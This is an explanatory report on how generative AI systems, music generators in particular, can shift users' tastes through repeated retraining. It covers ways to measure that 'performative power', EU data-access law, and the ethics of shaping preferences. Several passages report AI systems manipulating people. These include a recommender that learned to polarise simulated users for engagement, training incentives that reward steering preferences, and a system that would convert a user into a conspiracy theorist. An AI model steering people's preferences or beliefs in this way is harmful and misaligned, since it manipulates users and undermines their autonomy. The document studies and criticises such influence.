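The ceiling applies to one deployment. If a firm released a new model every month, and each one could move tastes by 0.01 from where the last one left them, tastes could move by 0.12 in a year. To put a ceiling on the year's gain, an investigator would have to treat the whole sequence of models as one action and measure people's tastes at the end of the year.

Each time it retrains, the firm might only be learning what its audience currently likes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. But their setup assumes that people's responses depend only on the current model, so it can't represent tastes that drift a little further each month.

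Wei and colleagues include that drift. In their model, p_t(x) is the share of the generator's output in round t that belongs to style x. Each style has a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, and all users share one taste vector, w_t. Their liking for a style, r(x), is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. The generator offers K candidates at a time. When K is 2, the chance that a user picks a song in style x over one in style y is

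1 / (1 + e^(−τ(r(x) − r(y))))

When τ is larger, small differences in liking affect the choice more. If τ is 1 and users like x more than y by 0.1, they pick x 52.5% of the time.

After the users have picked, the firm retrains the generator, and then the users' tastes move:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η)·p_ref(x) + η·p_t(x)·H_t(x)

w_{t+1} = (1 − β)·w_t + β·(average of φ over the new model's output)

In the equation for the generator, η is the share of training data that comes from users' picks. The rest comes from a fixed reference set, such as songs by human musicians, and p_ref(x) is the share of style x in that set. H_t(x) is the factor by which users' picking multiplies the share of style x, so it is above 1 when the style makes up a larger share of users' picks than of the generator's output. In the equation for tastes, β is the drift rate, the fraction of the distance to the new model's average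 output that users' tastes move.

### An example with two styles

Suppose a generator makes songs in two styles, A and B, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). At first, 60% of its songs are in style A, and users like both styles equally, at 0.5. Users choose between two songs at a time, with τ = 1. Their drift rate is 0.5, and the firm trains the generator only on the songs they pick.

Both songs are in the same style 52% of the time, and then the user's pick doesn't affect the mix of styles. In the other 48%, users choose between A and B. At first they pick each half the time, so A's share after retraining is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.5, which is still 0.6. But because most of the songs they hear are in style A, their liking for A rises to 0.55 and their liking for B falls to 0.45. In the next round they pick A in 52.5% of the mixed pairs, and A's share becomes 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.525, or 0.612.

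| Round | Share of songs in style A | Liking for A | Liking for B | Average liking for the songs on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.631 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.877 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.993 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Average liking almost doubles, although the songs in each style are no better than before. A firm that looked only at its approval figures would probably conclude that its new models were making better music.

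Drift causes the whole change here, since A's share would stay at 60% if tastes were fixed. Drift can even make a style win that users initially liked less. If they started out liking A at 0.35 and B at 0.65, A's share would first fall to about 55%. By then, users would have heard so much of A that they preferred it, and its share would climb toward 100%.

A firm that understood the drift could make only songs in style A from the start. Users' liking for those songs would then reach 0.75 after one round, whereas retraining on their picks takes ten rounds to bring average liking to about that level. Making only songs in style B would work equally well.

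Wei and colleagues prove that when a firm trains only on picks, any one style can take over permanently. Once the generator makes only that style and users' tastes match it, neither changes again. They also prove that a style with a big enough lead will reach this state. With the numbers in this example, their theorem guarantees this only if A starts with more than 95% of the songs and users' tastes are already close to A. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the takeover from 60%, which follows from the equations.

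### Adding other people's music

Reference data can prevent one style from taking over. If more than 20% of the training data in the two-style example came from a reference set with equal amounts of A and B, the generator would end up making equal amounts of both, whichever style started ahead. With 10%, the leading style would settle at about 87% of the output.

Wei and colleagues prove more generally that enough reference data leads to a single outcome from any starting point. With the choice rule in the two-style example, their condition requires reference data to make up about 99.7% of the training set, although a little over 20% is enough.

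When there is only one possible outcome, whoever chooses the reference data has a lot of influence over it. Wei and colleagues present an algorithm that finds the cheapest reference set that keeps chosen kinds of content above a minimum share. They point out that someone could also use it to filter content out.

In Suno's case, a record company might have some of this influence. Suno's product chief told Music Business Worldwide that Warner decided which of its music to hand over for training. If Suno's training worked as in Wei and colleagues' model, that decision would affect what Suno's users eventually came to like.

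But the resemblance is loose. In the model, each generator trains on the songs that users picked from the previous generator's output, so small advantages accumulate. Suno says that it trained v6 from scratch and uses picks to tune its models, so a style that was popular in v5 need not make up more of v6's training music. An advantage could still accumulate because the company carries over what it has learned about users' preferences. Suno also sells a version called v6-wild, which it describes as less predictable and more varied, so it has a commercial reason not to let one style dominate.

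### Real generators, simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on real image and text generators, with a formula in place of users. In the main experiments, an image generator made 10,000 pictures per round in ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and ships. The formula picked 5,000 of them according to a taste vector, and the researchers trained the generator on those.

When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes and the generator trained only on their picks, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant instead if users initially preferred them. When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, all ten categories stayed near 10% whichever preference the users started with. When half of each set was real photographs, the share of airplanes levelled off at around 50%. A text generator trained only on picks also shifted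 towards one category, with sports stories passing 90% by the tenth round.

Drifting tastes contributed little to the takeover in the experiments. The users wanted airplanes from the beginning, and at the drift rate of 0.01, 20 rounds could replace at most 18% of their original taste. At a drift rate of 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly, because the users' tastes first moved toward the varied pictures that the generator was still making. Drift can therefore cause a takeover when users are indifferent, as in the two-style example, but delay one when they start with a strong preference.

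The speed also depended on how users chose. The main experiments set τ to 5, which makes users very sensitive to small differences. With τ at 1, the categories stayed close to balanced for all 20 rounds. Offering two candidates instead of ten also slowed the takeover. A service like Suno, which offers two songs at a time to people who may not care much which they get, might therefore change slowly even if it trained only on users' picks.

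With τ at 5, the theorem guarantees stability only if picks make up no more than about one in ten billion training examples, but the stable runs in the experiments used one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their theorem describe the worst case.

The researchers chose the drift rate themselves, and the experiments with people in the previous section don't supply one for music or pictures. The basic model also gives everyone the same tastes. If half the audience loved A and the other half loved B, the average user would look indifferent, but perhaps few individuals would be easy to steer.

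### When does training reward steering?

Research on recommenders suggests that how much a generator could gain by steering depends mainly on how long a period it is trained to optimise over. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They propose using a model of users, fitted to past data, to estimate before deployment how a recommender would shift preferences, and penalising shifts beyond those the designer considers safe. The designer could, for example, treat the changes that would have happened without the recommender as safe. In simulations, recommenders with such a penalty avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

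*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing users' opinions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. In the paper's simulation, a system that recommended political content learned by trial and error to polarise the simulated users early on, because its later recommendations then succeeded more reliably.

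In the two-style example, a firm gains from steering only if training counts the second round. Users start out liking both styles at 0.5, so every mix of songs gets the same approval in the first round. Over two rounds, making only style A gets 0.5 and then 0.75, or 1.25 in total, while keeping the 60/40 mix gets 0.5 and then 0.51, or 1.01 in total.

A model trained on users' choices between two versions of a song is rewarded for producing the version a user picks, but not for changing what she will like next month. Repeated retraining on these choices can still shift tastes as a side effect. Rewarding the model for plays or subscriptions over several months would reward steering directly.

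Suno has a reason to look beyond listeners' immediate choices. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that a 10 or 15% preference for one model over another among test listeners doesn't reliably predict how much users will take to it or how much the product will grow. Such a company might decide which models to release by how much people keep using them. That would favour any model that made users fonder of its own songs, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

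## How could a generator's performative power be estimated?

The most direct way to estimate a generator's performative power is to assign people at random to different versions of it and record what they do. The company that runs the generator could run this experiment at any time, but outsiders can test only the changes they can make without access to the software.

### Reordering the candidates

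Powermeter's method would transfer fairly easily to a generator's website. A browser extension could put Suno's two songs for each request in random order and record which one the user keeps. When one song is acoustic and the other dance, the investigator can identify the effect of order by comparing how often people keep the dance song when it is listed first with how often they keep it when it is listed second.

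The extension would need to collect more data than Powermeter did. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recorded the position and type of each clicked element but never stored search terms or the sites people visited. A study of styles requires data on what each song sounds like. To protect privacy, the extension could label each song on the user's own computer and send only the label.

Powermeter also picked a new arrangement for each search. With a generator, it would be better to give each person one rule for the whole study, such as "dance first", because a song they keep today may affect what they ask for tomorrow.

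Powermeter only moved or hid page elements, but a browser extension could also preset a control, such as by opening Suno with its Variety slider at 0. This would let outsiders test something close to a new default. They still couldn't replace the model, and the extension wouldn't reach people who use a phone app.

### Randomising versions inside the firm

A firm can assign each user to a model or a default style for months. It can then measure the full effect on users of changing the model or style, including any change in how they write their requests.

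The analysis has to include people who leave. Suppose 50 users make only acoustic songs and 50 make only dance songs, and a new dance default drives away ten of the acoustic fans. Dance's share among the remaining users rises from 50% to 56% (50 out of 90), although nobody has changed what they make. To include the ten who left, the firm would have to ask them what they make now.

A third group that doesn't use the generator would reveal effects that both versions share. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports an experiment that compared an AI model the researchers had steered, the same model without steering, and a baseline of flip cards. On questions of public policy, both models changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the flip cards did, but the two models didn't differ significantly. On questions of finance, the steered model strengthened beliefs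 in more people than the unsteered one did.

### Staggered releases

If a firm releases a new model in some places before others, an investigator can use the late places as a comparison group. Suppose Belgium gets the model in September and France in November. Between August and October, the acoustic share of the songs people keep falls from 50% to 44% in Belgium and from 48% to 46% in France. The estimated effect is Belgium's six-point fall minus France's two-point fall, or four points.

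The mixture that Lee and Zrnic use for outside changes shows why the subtraction works. If the weight α stays constant, the change in Belgium's data is

(1 − α)[D(new) − D(old)] + α[P(after) − P(before)]

France still has the old model, so its data change only by the second term, and subtracting France's change from Belgium's leaves the first term. This works only if α and the outside change are the same in both countries. The investigator can check whether the two shares moved together in earlier months, though that doesn't guarantee they would have kept doing so.

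Firms rarely choose at random who gets a model first. If paying subscribers get it first, their habits may already have been changing differently from everyone else's. If everyone gets it on the same day, there is no later group to compare with.

### Whole communities

None of these designs fully measures how listeners influence one another. To include that influence, a firm could assign whole towns, or groups of people who often share songs, to one version or the other.

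It could also vary how many people in each town get the change. In the earlier example, a promotion raised a listener's chance of playing a song by 10 points, and each 10-point rise in the song's popularity raised everyone's chance of playing it by another 3 points.

| Share of the town that gets the promotion | Rise among people who get it | Rise among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
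| Half | 12 points | 2 points |
| Everyone | 14 points | – |

The difference between the "everyone" town and the "none" town is the full effect. Part of that effect comes from other listeners, as shown by the 2-point rise among people who never got the promotion.

The towns must not influence each other much, which is a hard condition to meet when people share songs online. The firm would also have to give each town its own charts, since a national chart would spread the effect between towns.

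### Choices after a period without the generator

To look for a taste shift, an investigator could recruit people who don't yet use a song generator and randomly assign each person a generator that defaults to acoustic songs, one that defaults to dance songs, or no generator. After three months, everyone would stop using generators for a month. They would then choose among unfamiliar songs by human musicians, ideally picking music they will go on to listen to.

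Comparing the first two groups shows how the default affects later choices, and comparing both with the third group shows the effect of having a generator at all. Repeating the test after another three months would show whether the effect fades.

During the month off, people would have to lose access to the songs they had made, or they would go on hearing the generator's style. If someone's streaming recommendations have adapted to three months of dance music, the service may also keep playing her dance music. The test therefore has to take place outside any recommender, and the investigator should record what people listened to during the month.

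### When opposite changes cancel

In an experiment that compares group averages, individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a new default leads half the listeners to raise jazz's share of their listening by 0.2 and the other half to lower it by 0.2, the measured effect is zero, although the average size of the individual changes is 0.2.

An investigator can recover some of the hidden effect by grouping people by what they played before the experiment. If jazz fans moved toward jazz and everyone else moved away from it, she would estimate effects of +0.2 and −0.2, take their absolute values and get the right answer, 0.2.

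She could also compare the distributions of listening in the two experimental groups. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change that could turn one distribution into the other, so the true average change must be at least as large. If everyone's jazz share is 0.5 under the old default, and half the listeners have a share of 0.3 and half 0.7 under the new default, the distance is 0.2.

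The distance between the two distributions can be zero even when individual people have changed. If some people moved from 0.4 to 0.6 while an equal number moved from 0.6 to 0.4, the distribution would stay the same. Grouping people by their earlier listening would reveal these changes.

### Distances that appear by chance

An estimated distance can also be too high, because distances can't be negative. Two random samples from the same population almost never have exactly the same genre shares, so the estimated distance between them is above zero even when the firm has changed nothing.

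If a population chooses acoustic songs 50% of the time, dance 30% and jazz 20%, two groups drawn from it will still differ by chance. With one choice recorded per person, the L1 distance between the groups' shares averages about 0.15 with 100 people in each group and about 0.05 with 1,000. Finer categories increase the distance, to about 0.25 with 50 equally popular genres and 1,000 people in each group.

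A placebo comparison shows how large a distance chance alone produces. The investigator takes people who all have the same version, splits them at random into two groups of the same size as the real ones, and calculates the distance between them. She repeats this many times. She should split the data by person rather than by song, because the songs one person keeps tend to be alike.

If the noise is about equally large in the real and placebo comparisons, subtracting the average placebo distance from the real estimate gives a figure that is, on average, no larger than the true distance.

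Measuring each person's change separately keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, but it requires a lot of data per person. Suppose each user keeps 20 songs a month, and treat every song as an independent draw from her genre shares. If nothing changes, the L1 distance between two of her months still averages 0.34. If a new default changes her underlying shares by 0.2 (a tenth of her songs change genre), the measured distance averages 0.40, double the true change. Subtracting the placebo (the average distance when nothing changes) leaves about 0.05, only a quarter of the true change. Adding a million more users would make both estimates more precise but no closer to 0.2, so the investigator would need more songs from each user.

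### How many people does a study need?

Small effects require large samples. If the outcome is one yes-or-no choice per person, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the usual share of people who say yes, and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting a change from 50% to 52% requires 9,800 people per group. A change of one point requires four times as many, about 39,000, and a change of ten points requires only about 400.

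A study with 400 people per group would be about the size of the experiment that hid Google's AI summaries. It would be large enough to detect the effect of a drastic change to a generator, but not the hypothetical taste shift in which one choice in a hundred changed genre.

The average effect also shrinks when a change doesn't reach most people. If a new default moves the people who accept it by ten points, but only a fifth of users accept it, the average effect is two points, and the study needs 25 times as many people as it would if everyone accepted it.

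Recording more data per person reduces the number of people needed. Suppose the outcome is the share of the music a person keeps in a month that is acoustic, and this share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across people. Detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 2,450 people per group. If the previous month's shares have a correlation of 0.7 with this month's, adjusting for them roughly halves that number.

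Assigning whole communities pushes the required sample size back up, because people in the same community resemble each other. The investigator has to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per community and ρ is the correlation between two members of the same community. With communities of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 34,000 people in nearly 700 communities, instead of the original 9,800 people.

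### Why a small estimate doesn't show that power is small

An estimate of zero may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. With 400 people per group and a usual share of 50%, the 95% interval around zero runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

Even a precise estimate of zero covers only the action tested, and two actions can have a larger effect together than separately. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that Google's top result lost more clicks when it was both demoted and placed below added boxes or ads than when only one of these changes was made. So a firm that finds little effect when it tests a new default and a new ordering separately hasn't shown that the two together would have little effect.

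A firm could look for stronger actions by trying many defaults on one set of users, then estimating the effect of the best one on new users, so that luck in the first test doesn't inflate the estimate. This can raise the lower bound on performative power, but it can't give an upper bound.

An upper bound requires an assumption about actions nobody has tried. Perdomo and colleagues use a suitable one, called sensitivity, in their theory. They assume that the distance between the data from two models is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. For an image generator, the investigator might assume that every 100 points on Midjourney's stylize setting changes the average style of people's downloads by at most two degrees. Raising the default from 100 to the maximum of 1,000 could then change it by at most 18 degrees. But this bound depends almost entirely on the assumption,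 because a test at 200 would not reveal whether the pictures change abruptly at 700.

The upper bound based on a generator's share of listening is safer because it doesn't depend on testing any actions, but it covers only direct effects.

### Who could run these studies?

| Design | The generator's company | A streaming service | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the candidates | Yes | No | Yes, with a browser extension |
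| Randomise the model or default | Yes | No | Only settings and versions that users can choose |
| Compare places with staggered releases | Yes, for its own users | Yes, for listening on its service | Partly, from songs that users publish |
| Assign whole communities | Yes | Only for promoting songs | Small ones, such as school classes |
| Test choices after a period without the generator | Yes, with volunteers | Yes, with volunteers | Yes, with volunteers |

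The company has the most control but sees little of what its users do elsewhere. It may also prefer a low estimate, and it could get one without falsifying data by testing a mild action for only a week. An outside auditor could prevent this by choosing the action, the outcome and the length of the study before the company runs it.

A streaming service has far more data on what people listen to, but it may not know which of its subscribers use a generator. It could more easily measure its own power over the audience for generated songs, by randomising how much it promotes them.

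Outsiders could pay volunteers to use an assigned version of Midjourney for a month. They could also run a downloadable image model themselves and change it however they liked. This second approach would show how much such a generator can steer people, though not how much Midjourney does.

### What European law lets researchers see

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, gives researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms and search engines. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a service directly for publicly accessible data. For other data, they must apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data for them.

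Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. The regulator normally has 80 working days to send the request or explain why it won't.

The data that researchers can request would suit a study of performative power well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples that include A/B test results, records of what each user saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and changelogs for content moderation systems. It also says that commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse access. However, a service can object that the data don't exist, and researchers can't use the rules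 to make a firm run a new experiment.

The larger obstacle is that the rules cover only services the EU has designated, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users there. The European Commission's list of 6 November 2026 doesn't include Suno, Udio, Midjourney, Sudowrite or Spotify. It does include ChatGPT, which can write stories and make pictures. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026 as a very large search engine with 159.1 million users. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports 28 designated services in total, the three newest of which must comply by January 2027.

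It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT that covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the 159.1 million figure counts users of its search function and that the status of ordinary chat remains open. They argue that chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. A researcher who wanted data on the stories people write with ChatGPT would probably first have to establish that chat does count as one.

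A generator can also come under the law as part of another service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that the law could cover large AI models if a designated service integrates them. The Commission has been investigating Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, since January 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the law has no separate category for very large AI platforms.

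Even with a designated service, the research must concern a "systemic risk" or what the service does about one. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency lists risks such as illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health, but not changes in artistic taste. A study of how generated songs affect teenagers' well-being might qualify, but a study of whether people now prefer dance music probably wouldn't. The law also names media pluralism, which leaves some room for cultural questions. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take clicks away from news sites.

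Access may also be slow or incomplete. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research. The European Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access to even public data.

YouTube is probably the most useful designated service for studying music. If a researcher could tie the question to a systemic risk, she could ask for the results of YouTube's own tests and for the listening histories of people who heard generated songs. She would learn more about YouTube's power than about Suno's, because YouTube may not know which generator made a song, or which version of it.

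## Does high performative power mean harm?

A firm with high performative power can greatly change what people do, but the change may help them, harm them or do neither. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a high value as a sign of "potential for harm to users" and a reason to investigate further, while showing actual harm requires a separate argument.

Low performative power doesn't rule out harm either. An average can hide severe harm to a few people, and comparing two versions of a generator misses any harm that both cause.

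### A case where power and harm coincide

Hardt and colleagues describe a simple case in which steering makes people worse off. A firm accepts every applicant whose value of a single feature, x, reaches a threshold. Applicants with a higher x are more likely to be suitable. Any applicant can raise x at a cost equal to the size of the change, but this doesn't make them more suitable. Applicants will spend up to Δγ, the surplus from acceptance, to reach the threshold.

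A firm that learns from applicants' original features sets its threshold at θ_SL, where an applicant is as likely to be suitable as not. People who start less than Δγ below the threshold then raise x to reach it, and the firm accepts them although most are unsuitable. A firm that takes this response into account chooses a higher threshold:

θ_PO = θ_SL + Δγ

Now reaching the threshold is worth the cost only for people who started at θ_SL or above, which are the people the firm wanted.

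In the earlier example, a streaming service requires songs to have a certain percentage of human performance. A musician would pay up to €40 to be on the service instead of her own website, which is enough to add 20 percentage points. Suppose the service wants songs that will find a loyal audience, and that songs usually do so if they were at least 50% human before any adjustment. A service that steers will require 70%. A musician whose song started at 60% would have met a 50% rule for free, but now she pays €20. One whose song started at 50% pays €40 and is no better off than on her website. The 70% rule reduces the service's mistakes but makes no musician better off.

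Hardt and colleagues set the distance equal to the applicant's cost in this case, so that performative power measures a burden. But it doesn't match the burden exactly for people whom the higher threshold shuts out. Under a 50% rule, a musician who started at 45% would spend €10 to add five points. Under the 70% rule, she gives up and removes those five points. Her song has changed by only €10 worth of human performance, but she is €30 worse off, because she loses the €40 surplus but saves €10.

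For audiences, the closest equivalent to the musicians' cost is effort. If a song generator's default changes to dance, people who want acoustic songs have to type more or try again, and an investigator could count the extra minutes. But people who accept the default make no extra effort, and if they come to love dance music, it isn't obvious that they have lost anything. Hardt and colleagues point out that a higher price in an ordinary market is worse for every buyer. A new style of music, however, may please some listeners and annoy others.

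### Is it wrong to shape taste?

Composers, editors and critics have always tried to change what people like, and people are often grateful when they succeed. A composer may write music that few people enjoy at first, and a critic may persuade readers to give it another chance. Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* caused an uproar at its premiere in 1913 and is now a standard concert piece.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose, as public health campaigns do with smoking. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes benign from malign influence and observes that people rely on each other's influence. On this view, changing someone's taste is not in itself a reason to object to a generator, just as it is not a reason to object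 to a good music teacher.

The case for concern is that a generator differs from a teacher in scale, method and openness. One generator can push millions of people in the same direction at once, whereas a critic has a limited readership and competes with critics who disagree. *The Ethics of Generative AI* mentions the worry that such systems could make overpowering influence easy. A firm can also use A/B tests to find the version people respond to best, without knowing why.

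Users may not know what the firm wants, either. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system's objectives gradually becoming part of what its users want, so that the system appears to be serving their wishes. People may also be bad at noticing hidden aims. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated manipulative AI agents much like a neutral one.

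Hidden aims and testing for response aren't new in music, since record companies have secretly paid radio stations to play songs and tried out singles on test audiences. Scale seems the more distinctive worry, because in a single day a firm can change the songs all its users get.

People disagree about how much they want AI to influence them. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the most disliked trait was advancing a position and trying to influence users, which 18% of respondents opposed. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions. They may object less to a generator that favours dance music.

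### Old preferences and new ones

Whether a change of taste was good for someone can depend on whether it is judged by their old taste or their new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The table gives the value of each action in one round, according to Bob's preferences before and after the change.

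| | Original preferences | Preferences as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show him nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

The best choice under either set of preferences is a bad one under the other. Scoring each round by the preferences Bob has at the time doesn't avoid this problem. Over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100, 100 and 100, a total of 100, while leaving him alone scores a total of 30. A system that maximised the total would therefore convert him.

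Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants one whenever she is tired. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of what happens to Diana. Because the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only them can distinguish the two cases.

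The cases of Bob and Diana are easy to judge because we can use reasons outside their preferences. Conspiracy theories are usually false, and exercise is usually healthy. A new taste in music is harder to judge, because dance music is neither truer nor healthier than acoustic music.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. If only the final preferences count, a system may change people however it likes, provided they approve in the end. If only the original ones count, a system can stop people from changing their minds even when they have good reasons to. The system can also make people miserable by giving them what they originally wanted, as in the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

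One of their own proposals accepts a system only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes. Under this rule, a music generator could introduce people to new styles only if this was no worse than doing nothing, judged by their old tastes.

Carroll and colleagues also compare their approach with performative power, which they describe as focused on how a firm steers people for its own benefit in a single step. The difficulty about old and new preferences would remain even if every firm cared only about its users.

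### Testing a generator that changes what someone loves

Suppose Greta loves acoustic songs. Over a year, a generator gradually adds electronic drums to the songs she requests, and she ends up loving dance music. The table shows how much she would value a life with each kind of music.

| | Life with acoustic music | Life with dance music |
|---|---|---|
| Greta before | 12 | 8 |
| Greta a year later, after the shift | 4 | 20 |
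| Greta a year later, if left alone | 12 | 8 |

Disclosure would deal with hidden aims. If the firm told Greta at the start that its generator tends to move people toward dance music, she could refuse to use it. If she carried on, the warning might not reduce the influence much, since warnings made no difference in the experiments with biased autocomplete. And if a generator shifts tastes as a side effect of retraining, the firm may not know about the shift and so can't disclose it.

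Greta can cancel her subscription whenever she likes, which protects her while she still prefers acoustic music and notices the drums. By the end of the year she no longer wants to leave, and if she did leave, she would keep her new taste. A low cancellation rate therefore can't show that the change was harmless.

**Endorsement on reflection.** Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for government "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. The test is whether people would judge that the nudge had made them better off if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Greta would say yes, but she would also have been content if the generator had left her alone. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, acknowledge that the test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions when people might be happy either way. A new favourite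 genre is a smaller change, but it raises the same problem.

Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change is an obvious repair, but it doesn't rule out every harmful change. It does rule out Greta's, since at first she would rather keep her acoustic music. But Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that people can approve at both times of a change that leaves them much worse off. In his example, a person slightly prefers having a child to remaining child-free. After they adopt, they value both lives far less but still slightly prefer being a parent. A generator might similarly leave a listener enjoying all music less but still liking the generator's songs best.

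Pettigrew's solution is to average the values that a person's present and future selves place on each life. If Greta, before the shift, gives her present self three times the weight of her future self, a life with dance music scores

(3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 20) = 11

The acoustic life scores 12, because she would value it at 12 throughout, so the shift fails with the first set of weights. With equal weights, the dance life scores 14 and the shift passes. The shift also has to pass from her later point of view, and it does with either set of weights. It therefore passes overall when her future self gets more than a third of the weight.

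Awkwardly, the averaging can make a generator's influence easier to justify when it is more powerful. If the firm could make Greta love dance music twice as much, at 40 instead of 20, the dance life would score 16 even with the original weights. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves, but he acknowledges that outsiders will struggle to discover the weights and that many people have never settled on any.

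Influence can also corrupt the judgement itself. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that changes what its users count as manipulation, so that they accept its methods as legitimate. A listener can also be glad of the music without being glad that a firm steered her toward it. Pettigrew recommends asking about the steering too, because some people would rather choose badly than let someone else influence their choice. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy, though he doesn't think this alone settles which ones are wrong.

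**Lost variety.** Greta's approval doesn't account for the effects on other people. If a million acoustic fans changed as she did, acoustic musicians would lose much of their audience, and some might stop recording. People who still loved acoustic music would then have less of it to choose from. But in a country where nearly everyone listened to acoustic music, the same change in Greta would add variety.

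### Can the distance measure harm?

An investigator can make performative power a closer measure of harm by using a person's welfare as the outcome. But if the distance is the absolute difference, a default that raised everyone's welfare would score as high as one that lowered it by the same amount. To measure harm, she would have to count only losses. That measure would not be a true distance, because reversing a loss gives a gain, and the earlier rule that a new starting point can at most double performative power would no longer hold.

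She would also have to decide whether to measure welfare by listeners' old tastes or their new ones. If everyone were like Greta, the average loss would be 4 by their old tastes, which value the acoustic life at 12 and the dance life at 8. The loss would be zero by their new tastes, which value the dance life 16 higher than the acoustic one. No extra data on listening could show which figure measures the harm.

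An investigator concerned about variety could measure it as the chance that two randomly chosen plays come from different genres. If 50% of a country's plays are acoustic music, 30% are dance and 20% are jazz, that chance is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.62. Variety is a property of a whole population, so the country becomes the single unit u in the formula, and an experiment would need many countries or separate communities.

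| Acoustic, dance and jazz shares | L1 distance from today | Chance that two plays differ in genre |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (today) | 0 | 0.62 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.6 | 0.56 |

A moderate shift toward dance makes the country's listening slightly more varied, while a large one makes it less varied. This measure treats every difference between genres as equally valuable, so someone who thinks losing jazz would be worse than losing dance music would need a different measure.

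The score also doesn't separate variety within each person's listening from variety between people. The country would score 0.67 if all listeners split their time equally among the three genres, and also if a third of them played only acoustic music, a third only dance and a third only jazz. A generator that turned the second country into the first would broaden each person's listening but make everyone's listening alike. Whether that counts as harm depends on which kind of variety the investigator values.
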